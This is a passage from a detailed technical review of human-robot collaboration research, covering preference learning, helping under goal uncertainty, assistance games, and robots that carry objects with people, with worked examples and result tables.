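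Still, 14 of the 18 people preferred the proactive robot. On seven-point scales, participants rated its contribution to the team 4.2, against 3.3 for the reactive robot, and its intelligence 5.4, against 3.4. They rated fluency 5.7 with the proactive robot and 5.0 with the reactive one, a difference just short of statistical significance. The intelligence ratings deserve some scepticism because one of the three statements used to measure intelligence was "The robot accurately anticipated my actions", which the reactive robot did not try to do.

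Trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. The researchers think this is because the participants confirmed every delivery, so neither robot could bring a wrong part. For the same reason, the trial can't show how people would react to a robot that acted on its predictions without asking.

The screen makes the result harder to interpret. Some participants said they liked making fewer clicks, and others said the highlighted action saved them from remembering what came next. They might have been nearly as pleased if the screen had predicted the next action but the arm had waited for commands.

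The trial compared a reactive robot with a proactive one that used both the practice task and the updates, so it can't show that transfer helped anyone. A proactive robot starting from random weights would have predicted about 79% of the actions instead of 82%, and would probably have saved almost as much waiting.

The study found no significant effect on total time or trust, but in USC Viterbi's announcement, Nemlekar said that such robots could save people time "and even build trust with them." The study tested only one model airplane, but Nikolaidis, the senior researcher, expected preferences to transfer in other activities too, such as cooking and house repairs. The participants were all graduate students, and they had planned their sequences beforehand. A worker who makes decisions along the way might benefit more from a robot that keeps track of the next step.

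### A weak starting point makes transfer look stronger

An experiment on a different kind of transfer produced a much larger effect. In *Enhancing Team Performance with Transfer Learning During Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Learning*, Tsitos and Dagioglou (2022) had people steer a robot arm together with a learning program. The person controlled movement along one axis and the program controlled the other. They had 30 seconds to bring a laser dot to the centre of a square and slow it down there.

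In one group, the program learned from scratch. In the other, it copied the actions of a program that had trained with one of the researchers, who had about ten hours of experience. It copied about 70% of the time at first and less often with each training game. The researchers measured success in separate test games, in which the program used only what it had learned itself. By the end, the teams with transfer won nearly all of these games, while the teams without it won fewer than two in ten on average.

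Teams took 33.7 minutes to play all 150 games with transfer and 73.1 minutes without it. Every team played the same number of games, and a game ended early only if the team won, so the difference in time comes from winning rather than from needing less training. A team that lost every game would take 75 minutes, so the teams without transfer hardly ever won.

The analysis included eight teams in each group. The researchers excluded a ninth team from the group without transfer as an outlier because it did too well. That team won three games in the first round by luck, which gave the program something to learn from, and it won 25 of its first 40 games overall. The next best team in the group won five. The lucky first round apparently gave the excluded team much of the benefit that teams with transfer got from the expert.

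The comparison helps explain the small effect in the airplane study. In the laser game, the program that started from scratch moved randomly at first and rarely reached the goal, so almost any useful example would have helped. With random weights, the airplane robot was already right about four times in five. The size of a transfer effect depends heavily on how good the alternative is, so percentages from different experiments are hard to compare.

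The laser game also transferred a skill, because the expert's program showed how to reach the target but not how a particular new partner liked to play. People in the transfer group rated the teamwork as more fluent than the other group did, but they didn't trust the robot more. Both groups rated trust lower than any other scale.

### Measuring the reward function itself

Prediction accuracy measures only whether the robot's top choice matches what the person did. A robot might get that choice right for the wrong reasons, or rank the alternatives so badly that it fails when the favorite is unavailable. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) used three measures that compare reward functions more fully.

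One measure compares how the person's true reward function and the learned one rank a set of possible behaviours in the new setting. For each function, the exponential formula from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning converts the behaviours' rewards into shares that add up to 100%. The measure is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of shares.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three ways of finishing a cart have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, which give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the robot has learned rewards of 12, 11 and 10, the distance is 0, because adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the shares. If it has swapped the rewards of the two worst options, the distance is 0.22, and if it has swapped those of the two best, 0.59. The robot's accuracy would be the same in the first two cases, since it puts the right option first in both.

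Another measure, log-likelihood, accounts for the robot's confidence. A robot that gave 90% probability to the option the person chose scores −0.11 (the natural logarithm of 0.9). At 60% it would score −0.51, and at 10% it would score −2.30. Confidence matters when a robot has to decide whether to act, because it can't tell from an average accuracy of 82% which predictions are safe enough to act on. Nemlekar and colleagues suggest that a future version could deliver parts without asking when its confidence is high.

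The third measure, called EPIC distance, compares two reward functions after removing certain differences that cannot affect which behaviour is best.

Ellis and colleagues used these measures to choose questions as well as to score the results. Their robot asks a person to compare two behaviours, picking the pair whose answer should most improve agreement in the new setting. The usual method, like the information-gain score for practice tasks, selects whatever reveals most about the weights. In one simulation, the robot learned where to hold a spoon for a patient by asking about movements of one model of robot arm, then had to apply what it learned to a different model. Their method did better than the usual one on all three measures.

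The people in these experiments were simulated too, and gave answers consistent with their reward function about 95% of the time. Simulation matters because the ranking measure and EPIC distance both need the true reward function, which can't be observed directly in a real worker. Log-likelihood is easier to use with real people. A researcher could ask workers to choose between pairs of orders for a product they have not built yet, and score the probabilities the robot had given to their choices.

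### New tasks in the home

A household robot faces far more kinds of task than an assembly robot, so learning each one separately would take too long. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) tested whether a robot could use a person's opinions about some tasks to predict their opinions about others. The preferences concerned who should do each task, and the robot had to choose between doing it now, doing it later, reminding the person, and leaving it alone.

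The researchers interviewed five people aged between 65 and 85 about 74 to 85 tasks each. The participants disagreed a lot. One trusted a robot to mix cake batter because it could follow a recipe, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it alone. Agreement between pairs of participants averaged 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least for these preferences, another person's answers would be a poor substitute for a person's own.

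The system, TAACo, describes every task with general concepts, such as how fragile an object is or how mundane a chore is. The language model GPT-4 scores how well each concept fits the task. A small neural network then learns from one person's answers which concepts matter to that person. The scores are similar to the effort ratings in the airplane study, but people can add new concepts in their own words when they explain an answer.

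After feedback on 40 tasks, TAACo chose the right response for 71% of the tasks it had not seen. With the same feedback, GPT-4 on its own was right for about 61%, and a system of explicit rules for 46%. With feedback on only ten tasks, TAACo was no better than GPT-4. Its advantage came from learning about the individual, which took more feedback than some people may be willing to give.

As with the airplane, much of the remaining error came from the features, because GPT-4 sometimes scored a concept incorrectly. For example, it marked a pot as involving an open flame. When the researchers corrected the scores using the participants' own explanations, accuracy rose to 89%. Other errors came from gaps in the feedback. One participant did not want the robot to touch a pet, but neither of the two pet-grooming tasks was among the examples the system learned from.

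Patel and Chernova also sorted the errors by their consequences. In 9% of cases, TAACo would have done something the person wanted it to leave alone. Most of its errors were skipped tasks, which are usually easier to correct. For the two other systems, doing a forbidden task was the most common error. A single accuracy score would not show this difference, which may matter more to the person than ten points of accuracy. However, the answers came from interviews, and the researchers used a physical robot only for a demonstration. People may feel differently when an actual robot is at the stove.

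A robot that learned from everyday requests could make interviews unnecessary. In *PARAssist*, Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) describe each task by its physical and mental demands and compare the tasks a person does alone with those they ask the robot to do. If a receptionist usually asks for help when a job involves walking, the robot can interpret "assist the student" as a request to show the student the way. This avoids tying the preference to one task. But people also do things themselves because the robot is busy or they have forgotten about it, and the method would count those choices as preferences too.

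### Asking instead of remembering

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for household assistants with 16 simulated users, who each have about 14 preferences, such as pouring the cereal before the milk. An assistant has to prepare breakfast in a text-based simulation and can ask the user questions as it works. The researchers trained their assistant with 12 of the users and tested it with the other four.

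On the unseen users, it satisfied 42.9% of the preferences that applied and asked about 10 questions per breakfast. An untrained model that reasoned step by step satisfied 36.8% and asked two or three questions. A model that asked before every action reached 50.8% but asked 22 questions, and one that never asked reached 28.6%. A model that had access to all the preferences still satisfied only 65.5%, because it skipped steps such as buttering the toast, and the benchmark counts the preferences for an unfinished step as violated.

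The users and kitchens in the test were new, but the eight breakfast tasks were the same as in training. The assistant started every breakfast with no knowledge of the user. It had learned how to ask useful questions, which explains why it did almost as well with new users as with training users (42.9% and 44.1%). To test transfer of preferences, the benchmark would have to have the assistant make a user an omelet one day and toast the next, and check whether it needed fewer questions for the toast. Patel and colleagues leave learning from earlier interactions to future work.

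Better questions may reduce the need for such memory. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that estimates how much an answer would improve its next action, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the trouble of answering. On *ADAPT*, it satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences without any training, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a model that always asked, perhaps because constant questions are often bad ones. In the original tests, the model that asked before every action sometimes asked about things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

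## Helping while the person's goal is still uncertain

Asking a person what they want isn't always practical. In a loud workshop, for example, they may not hear the question. A robot that doesn't ask has to decide what to do while several goals are still plausible. It can wait until one goal is likely enough before helping with it. It can hedge, by choosing an action that is useful for several goals. Or it can probe, by acting in a way that leads the person to reveal their goal.

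Most early systems waited until they were confident of the person's goal before helping, an approach researchers call predict-then-act. But a goal may become clear only when the person has almost reached it. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, had people use a joystick to steer a robot arm with a fork towards one of three bites of food. The predict-then-act program helped only 31% of the time, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to start. Much of the work, turning the fork and bringing it close to the food, was the same for every bite. A program that could act before settling on one bite could begin this part at once, and participants said this early help was the most useful.

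### Averaging the cost over the goals

Suppose three boxes stand in a row between a person and a robot. The person has to tie a ribbon around each box and the robot has to stamp each one, but they can't both work on the same box. From the movement of the person's hand, the robot gives box 1 a probability of 45%, box 2 a probability of 40% and box 3 a probability of 15%. The robot needs 6 seconds to reach and stamp box 1, 4 for box 2 and 5 for box 3. If it picks the person's box, it loses another 10 seconds backing out and going elsewhere. (All these numbers are invented.)

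| Robot heads for | Person wants box 1 (45%) | Person wants box 2 (40%) | Person wants box 3 (15%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 16 s | 6 s | 6 s | 10.5 s |
| Box 2 | 4 s | 14 s | 4 s | 8.0 s |
| Box 3 | 5 s | 5 s | 15 s | 6.5 s |

The person most likely wants box 1 but may well want box 2, so heading for box 3 is better on average than heading for box 2. A robot that considered only the most likely goal would head for box 2, because it is the quickest of the remaining boxes. A predict-then-act robot with a 50% threshold would not move yet. If the person's hand then turns towards box 1 and the probability that they want box 2 falls to 20%, the average time for heading to box 2 drops to 6.0 seconds, and the robot should switch to box 2.

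The last column follows the formula

Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(a)

where b(g) is the probability of goal g in the robot's belief. Q_g(a) is the cost of taking action a now and then acting as well as possible, if g is the goal.

This method, called hindsight optimization, is a shortcut. The full problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which the person's goal is the hidden part of the state. An exact solution would account for everything the robot might learn later, so the robot would wait, hedge or probe for information, whichever had the best expected outcome. Computing that solution is not feasible for an arm that can move in any direction at any moment. Hindsight optimization assumes that the robot will know the goal for certain right after its next movement, so the robot only has to solve an ordinary planning problem for each goal and average the results. But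 it will never probe, because it assumes it will learn the goal anyway.

### Stamping boxes next to a person

Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues tested this planner on a gift-wrapping task much like the example, with four boxes (*Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, 2016). A camera tracked the person's hand. Someone who wants a particular box should stay close to the shortest path to it, so the likelihood of each box falls exponentially with the hand's detour. The detour is the distance moved so far, plus the shortest distance left to the box, minus the shortest distance from the starting point to the box.

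For example, suppose a person's hand started 45 cm from each of two boxes and has moved 30 cm. If it is now 20 cm from the first box and 30 cm from the second, the detours are 5 cm and 15 cm. If each 10 cm of detour makes a box less likely by a factor of e (about 2.7), the first box is about 2.7 times as likely as the second.

The 28 participants each did the task with three versions of the robot. One stamped the boxes in a random order fixed in advance. The predict-then-act version waited until one box had a 50% probability of being the person's goal, then stamped a different box without checking the person's goal again. The third version averaged the costs of its actions over the person's possible goals, weighted by their probability, and kept adjusting its path. The researchers analysed the results of 26 participants.

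| | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Averaging over the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Time the robot took | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time until both had finished | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |

The tracking system counted a collision when the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. Avoiding collisions took extra time, and the robot that averaged was the slowest. But people waited for it 0.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for the robot with the fixed order. According to the paper's summary, people also waited less than with predict-then-act, but the reported tests show a significant difference only from the fixed order.

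People gave lower ratings when a collision occurred, but once the researchers accounted for collisions, the version of the robot made no significant difference to the ratings. So the planner may have improved ratings indirectly, by avoiding collisions.

The study is weaker evidence for hedging than it seems, because the two predictive robots differed in more than one way. The averaging robot acted while the person's goal was still uncertain, but it also kept watching and changed course when the person did. The predict-then-act robot stopped watching once it had chosen a goal. A robot that waited for 50% confidence and then kept watching might also have avoided most of the collisions. Pellegrinelli and colleagues also assumed that the person's movements did not depend on the robot's, which is implausible when both are reaching for the same row of boxes.

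### Early help and the feeling of control

In shared control, where the person steers the robot, early help can speed up the task and still be unwelcome. Before the feeding study, Javdani and colleagues had ten people with experience in robotics use joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. The hedging program moved towards all the objects from the start. Participants were faster with it and moved the joysticks less than with predict-then-act. But they felt less in control, and their answers favoured predict-then-act, though not significantly. One participant found the hedging program faster but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

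Joystick recordings help explain the disagreement. Some people who liked the program let it control most of the movement and only nudged it towards the right object. People who preferred predict-then-act often pushed against the program.

Feeding was harder because the joystick could control only two kinds of movement at a time. People speared their intended bite more often with the hedging program than with predict-then-act or no help, and they preferred the hedging program. People may be willing to give up more control when a task is tedious to do alone. But the two studies used different robots and participants, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

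The programs also had to avoid treating their own movements as evidence of the person's goal. An arm drifting towards the cup suggests that the person wants the cup, but the program may have caused the drift. Javdani and colleagues therefore updated the belief using only the person's joystick movements, not the movements the program had added.

### A reward that only the person knows

Hindsight optimization treats the person as somebody to observe, but people who know that a robot is trying to help can make their goals easier to see. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this situation as a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game.

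The game extends a Markov decision process to two players, the person and the robot. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and θ, which stands for whatever the person wants. Both players receive the same reward and try to maximise its expected total,

E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)]

where t counts the steps and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with probabilities for its possible values and learns from what the person does. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as they would if the robot weren't there. In the game, the person has a reason to act informatively, because a better-informed robot earns more for both. As *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains, the word "cooperative" in the original name refers to this incentive.

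Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If all values of θ are equally likely and the robot hasn't seen what the person made, it should hedge by making 50 of each. That is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 of one kind is worth only 45 on average.

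Now suppose θ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes the person is ignoring it can conclude only that θ is above 0.5, or 0.75 on average. It then makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04, but the robot learns that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting as if alone is not always the person's best strategy.

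They also prove that the game can be turned into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, in which the robot's belief about θ is all it needs to remember from the past. This problem is simpler but still very hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person already knows θ to cut the complexity by an exponential factor, and removes the need to assume a perfectly rational person. In its solutions to larger problems, the person taught and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching. Even so, most assistance games stayed small, with about ten possible goals.

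### Building a house the assistant cannot see

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled the idea up to the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant, a computer program, cannot see. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. An action earns 1 point if it brings the building one step closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it takes the building one step further away. Ignoring later effects, placing a block is therefore worthwhile when the assistant is more than 50% confident that it fits the plan. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it, need very little knowledge of the plan.

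PPO, a standard learning method that adjusts a program's behaviour by trial and error, failed at this task. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best of several adjusted versions built only about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program then simulates possible sequences of actions and uses the predictions to estimate their rewards, and the network learns from the results. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house. The person needed 158 building actions instead of 200, and the house was more complete.

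The assistant needs a realistic simulated person to practise with. Programs trained to build as well as possible were much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Programs that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly, apparently because small errors added up. The best model combined imitation with planning and completed 75% of a house on its own in ten minutes, close to the 80% that people completed.

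Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people build a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

Participants particularly liked how the assistant handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it often removed the others itself. It used the correction to revise its guess about the whole house, so the person didn't have to undo every mistake. But removing a block in Minecraft takes a single action, and a misplaced block can't hurt anybody. An assistant that learned to act on any guess slightly more likely to be right than wrong would be a nuisance at a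 real workbench.

In this experiment, the researchers also trained only the assistant, which learned to respond to a fixed model of the person. They did not compute how a person should teach, so the results don't show how much it would have helped if the person had taught more deliberately.

### Acting to find out

A robot can also seek information about a person's goal by acting and watching the response. In *A Novel Approach To Proactive Human-Robot Cooperation* (2005), Schrempf, Hanebeck and colleagues compared this to a waiter at a party who holds out a bottle. The guest either offers a glass or pulls it back, and the waiter learns without asking whether to pour.

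A proposed robot designed at the University of Karlsruhe would act when the person's intention was clear and stay idle when it could not infer one. If two or three intentions were plausible, it would pick one and start the matching task while watching how the person reacted. If the person's behaviour supported the guess, or revealed nothing, the robot would carry on. If the guess was wrong, it would stop, perhaps reverse some of its movements, and start again.

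The robot would start the task likely to leave the least uncertainty about the person's intention. It measures uncertainty by entropy, using the same formula as the information-gain score for practice tasks, except that here a lower value is better. If three intentions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.57. Suppose people with the first intention would react to a task differently from everyone else. There is a 40% chance that the reaction identifies the person's intention, leaving an entropy of 0, and a 60% chance that two equally likely intentions remain, leaving an entropy of 1. The expected entropy is therefore 0.6. A task that everyone reacts to in the same way would leave it at 1.57.

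The proposal's example uses the same probabilities and gets 0.53 for one action and 1.04 for another. The calculation doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and the two figures just sum to the original 1.57. The idea is sound, but the example doesn't show which action is better.

Entropy also doesn't account for an action's consequences, including whether the robot can undo it. Schrempf and colleagues suggested a test in which a robot holding a drink can must decide whether to fill a person's cup or put the can on their tray. The robot can easily take back a movement towards the tray, but not a drink it has started to pour. They mention choosing the safest action, or one that divides naturally into stages, as alternatives to minimising entropy. They did not report an experiment.

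### Critical decision points

In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) built a planner that balances learning the person's goal against making progress on the task. It looks for critical decision points, where people with different goals would act differently next.

The robot has a list of goals and, for each goal, a collection of ways in which someone might pursue it. These give the probabilities of the person's next action under each goal. The disagreement in state s, after the history of actions H, is

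M(s, H) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

where π_i is the set of probabilities of the next action under goal i, D is the distance between two such sets, and the sum runs over every pair of goals. A state is a critical decision point if M is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the person could be making a smoothie, a parfait or oatmeal, and D is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common. If the next step in every recipe is to fetch a spoon, M is 0 and watching the person do it doesn't help the robot identify the dish. If the next step is to put something in the blender for a smoothie, in a glass for a parfait and in a pan for oatmeal, D is 1 for all three pairs of dishes and M is 3. Differences between two ways of making the same smoothie don't add to M, because the robot is trying to identify the dish.

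To reach such a state, the robot simulates its own possible actions and the person's likely responses, four moves ahead. Considering every action would take too long, so it follows only the five most likely at each point. It scores each possible future by how well the robot's actions fit many of the possible goals and how much the robot's belief is likely to change. Then it takes the first action on the best path, watches the person's response and plans again.

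In the kitchen, the robot often does general jobs itself, such as fetching the spoon and collecting the water. These jobs are useful for many recipes, so the robot can help before it knows which dish the person is making. Doing them also influences what the person does next, because the remaining steps are more specific to the dish, and the robot can learn more about the person's goal from them.

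Ghose and colleagues tested the planner with simulated people and 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average if nobody did anything unnecessary.

| Method | Extra steps per meal |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the full history | 0.70 |
| Choosing actions mainly for the information they give | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring past actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which infers the goal without steering the person | 11.0 |

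The new planner usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. The difference in steps between it and the rival methods is large, but the researchers had to adapt those methods to a kitchen where partners take turns. Bayesian Delegation, for example, was designed for partners who act at the same time.

The comparison with the version that ignored past actions is easier to interpret because the two share the same basic idea. Without the history, the robot fetched combinations of items that no recipe used. Both parts of the score also mattered. A robot that only favored general actions predicted the goal well but took unnecessary steps, while one that only tried to change its belief took fewer of them but predicted the goal poorly.

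In trials with a real robot arm, one of the researchers played the person and said each action aloud. The planner needed one extra step for a kale and tomato smoothie and three for a nut and chocolate parfait, while the other methods needed between seven and ten. Some of the extra steps for the parfait were spent fetching strawberries and blueberries, because the robot had confused the dish with a similar one containing fruit. These trials show that the planner can run on a robot, but they don't show how people unfamiliar with it would react.

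### What steering costs the person

A robot that steers people towards actions that reveal their goal may make them do work they would rather avoid, or do it in an order they don't like. Javdani and colleagues raised this problem for shared control, where such a robot would move the arm to wherever the person's next command would be most informative, even if that was out of the person's way. They cite earlier work suggesting that people get frustrated when a system treats them mainly as a source of answers, and they see it as an advantage that hindsight optimization never does this.

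Ghose and colleagues address the problem by weighting progress and information separately. In the kitchen, the weights were 1 for progress and 10 for information, but the two scores use different scales, so information did not necessarily count ten times as much. When no reachable state would reveal much, progress has more influence on the choice. The low number of extra steps suggests the robot rarely wasted time gathering information.

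But extra steps measure only part of how the robot's choices affect a person. The simulated cooks had no preferred order beyond what the recipe required, and every step took the same time. A real cook might want to fetch the spoons and leave the chopping to the robot. If the robot took the general jobs first, it would leave that person the work they hoped to avoid, and the step count would not change. The rules also made steering easier, because neither partner could wait or repeat an action. A real person can wait to see what the robot does, and then the robot learns very little.

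The planner also works on people who don't want to be predicted. In a game of hide-and-seek with real robots, the seeking robot drove a hider, controlled by a researcher, towards places where the next move would reveal the hider's route. It caught the hider in 27 steps on average, compared with about 51 for a robot that only tried to get closer. This is fair in a game, but someone at home might want to know that the robot is choosing its actions partly to learn about them. Without a study of people who haven't been told, it is hard to say how much they would notice or mind.

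### When the goal changes

Most of these methods need a list of possible goals, whether boxes, bites of food or recipes. AssistanceZero avoids an explicit list by predicting each block separately, but it still learned from a collection of houses. Many of the methods also assume the goal stays the same throughout the task. The gift-wrapping robot is a partial exception, since it could change course when the person reached for a different box.

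A robot that assumes the person's goal is fixed can be slow to notice a change. Suppose it is 99% sure that the person is making a salad and 1% sure of a stew, and the person switches to the stew. If each new action is four times as likely for a stew as for a salad, the odds after three actions are still 99 to 64 in favor of the salad. The robot favors the stew only after the fourth action. To keep its belief from becoming too firm, the robot can allow for a small probability of a change at every step, as in the Karlsruhe proposal.

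The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) explicitly checks whether the person's goal has changed. It tracks up to three groups of past actions, where all the actions in a group could belong to the same recipe, and adds each new action to every group. If no group still fits a recipe, the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It then looks for past actions that might still be useful, dropping the most specialised ones first. For example, chopped vegetables are still useful if the person switches from salad to stew.

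They tested this on all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes from a list of 30, again with simulated people, some of whom made a mistake at one step in ten. After the person switched recipes, the robot identified the new one sooner than a Bayesian method that allowed for a switch at every step, and the person and robot needed fewer extra steps. In a demonstration with a real robot, a researcher switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait, and the robot noticed the change when the yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender.

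As long as one group of actions still fits a recipe, the robot can't be sure that the person has switched dishes, so it may keep helping with the old dish while the new one uses the same steps. A mistake can also look like a change of mind, since both produce an action that doesn't fit. The robot needed 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action, even on a fast graphics processor. It also relied on the list of recipes, a requirement Ghose and colleagues plan to remove.

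## Carrying an object together

The kitchen robots could check their predictions only once the person took the next step. When a person and a robot carry something together, the person can correct the robot at any moment by pushing or pulling on the object.

The hard part is deciding how far the robot should give way. A robot that only yields never resists the person, but it moves only when pushed, so they have to drag it along as well as steer. If the robot follows its own plan, it can do its share of the moving, but it resists anyone who wants to go another way. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025) quotes a participant who called such a robot "a bad teammate that only does what they think is right".

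Many robots that carry objects with a person follow that person's lead. *PAINT* (Cao, An et al., 2026) trained a four-legged robot to estimate its partner's push from the movements of its own arm joints and to walk in that direction, faster for a harder push. Other robots switch roles. The humanoid in *COLA* (Du, Li et al., 2025) follows its partner when its speed command is zero and leads when it receives a command to move. The robot arm in *Generative Action-Chunk Sampling for Adaptive Stiffness Control in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) yields while the person pushes the object in one of four directions, then stiffens and helps move it that way. If it misreads the push, it will presumably be stiff when the person needs to correct it.

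*Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2026) presents PROACT, a system that moves the object the way it predicts two people would, while also yielding to the person's push.

### Predicting the object's next motion

PROACT predicts how the object will move over the next second. It doesn't infer the person's goal, because the person and the robot agree on the destination beforehand.

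The training data came from *Classification of Co-Manipulation Modus with Human-Human Teams* (Freeman, Moss and colleagues, 2024), in which pairs of people carried a 27 kg box, shaped like a stretcher, through an obstacle course. That paper reports 30 pairs, while the PROACT paper reports 31. Each pair repeated the course while imagining that they were rushing an injured friend to a doctor, working for movers whose boss would punish any bump, or carrying a bomb that might go off if it shook. On other rounds they moved however felt normal.

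The predictor is a transformer, a type of neural network that learns how the items in a sequence relate to one another. Its input is the object's position, orientation and velocity over the past three seconds, plus the nearby part of a planned route. The route is a line of points 10 cm apart, with no speeds or times. The transformer predicts 20 velocities for the next second, each covering movement in three directions and rotation about three axes. The robot uses only the first velocity, then predicts again a twentieth of a second later.

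The model's input does not specify whether the person is in a hurry or being careful, but their recent motion may indicate it. Freeman and colleagues distinguished three manners of carrying with up to 89% accuracy from three seconds of data, although they also used force measurements. PROACT might therefore detect a person's preference for moving slowly during a trip, but it cannot store that preference for the next one.

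To test the predictions, Yang and Mavrogiannis recorded 22 trips by human pairs in a different room. The transformer made smaller errors than both a hand-designed planner and a baseline that assumed the object would keep its current velocity. The baseline predicted movement from place to place about as well as the transformer did, but the transformer was better at predicting rotation. It is therefore probably most useful at corners.

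### Correcting the prediction with a push

The robot combines its prediction with the person's push using admittance control, a method that turns a measured force into a movement. A sensor in the robot's wrist measures the force, and the controller calculates a velocity to add to the predicted one:

new added velocity = old added velocity + (force − D × old added velocity) × Δt ÷ M

The designer chooses the virtual mass M and the virtual damping D, which together determine how heavy and sluggish the robot feels. Δt is the time between updates, here 2 milliseconds.

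Under a steady push, the added velocity grows until D times that velocity equals the force. From then on,

added velocity = force ÷ D

Suppose the robot predicts that the object will move forward at 0.3 metres per second, but the person wants to stop. With a damping of 40 newtons per metre per second, a backward push of 12 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a 1.2 kg weight, reduces the robot's speed by 0.3 metres per second and stops it. A push of 6 newtons would halve its speed, and one of 16 newtons would make it back away at 0.1 metres per second.

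PROACT uses a lower damping of 25, so a force of 7.5 newtons is enough to cancel the same prediction. That is the force after the controller has cleaned up the sensor signal. The cleanup also discards forces below 5 newtons, so a very light touch has no effect. With PROACT's virtual mass of 2 kg, the added velocity gets about 63% of the way to its final value in 0.08 seconds (M ÷ D). The filter that smooths the signal adds a longer lag of about 0.2 seconds.

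The person can therefore correct a wrong prediction continuously, without the robot having to recognize the error. When the person stops pushing, the added velocity fades and the robot goes back to following its prediction. The prediction may have changed by then, because the three-second history now includes the slower movement.

A purely yielding robot follows the same equation with a predicted velocity of zero. The average speed with such a robot in the PROACT trials was 0.445 metres per second, and holding that speed takes a constant push of about 11 newtons. If PROACT's prediction is exactly right, the person doesn't have to push at all.

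Lower damping would make corrections easier still, up to a point. Tebaldi, Onfiani and Biagiotti (2025) showed in *On the Analysis of Stability, Sensitivity and Transparency in Variable Admittance Control* that low virtual mass and damping, combined with the delays in a real robot, can make the robot vibrate without stopping. They confirmed this with a robot arm that a person guided by a handle.

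The last stage, the whole-body controller, converts the combined velocity into speeds for the arm's joints and the wheeled base. If the motion would be too fast for the robot, the controller slows it down without changing its direction. It also limits how fast the base can approach an obstacle, however hard the person pushes. At 40 cm from the obstacle, the limit is 20 cm per second.

### The trials

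Six people from Yang and Mavrogiannis's research group, none of whom had used the system before, carried a storage container with the robot through a small course with several turns. Each person made 18 trips, six with each of three controllers, without knowing which one was active. All three controllers yielded to pushes in the same way and differed only in the velocity they started from. That velocity was zero for the controller that only yielded, the output of a hand-designed planner for the second, and the transformer's prediction for PROACT.

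| | Yielding only | Hand-designed planner | PROACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trips | 36 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| Time per trip | 20.1 s | 18.8 s | 17.5 s |
| Average force | 13.4 N | 9.3 N | 8.2 N |
| Interaction work | 115.4 J | 59.2 J | 47.1 J |
| Average acceleration | 0.50 m/s² | 0.84 m/s² | 0.84 m/s² |

Interaction work is the sum of force times distance at the robot's gripper. For instance, a steady push of 10 newtons over 5 metres is 50 joules. PROACT reduced this work by 59.2% and the time per trip by 12.9% compared with the yielding robot. Compared with the planner, it reduced them by 20.4% and 6.9%. The yielding robot tended to get stuck in corners, and the person had to maneuver it out.

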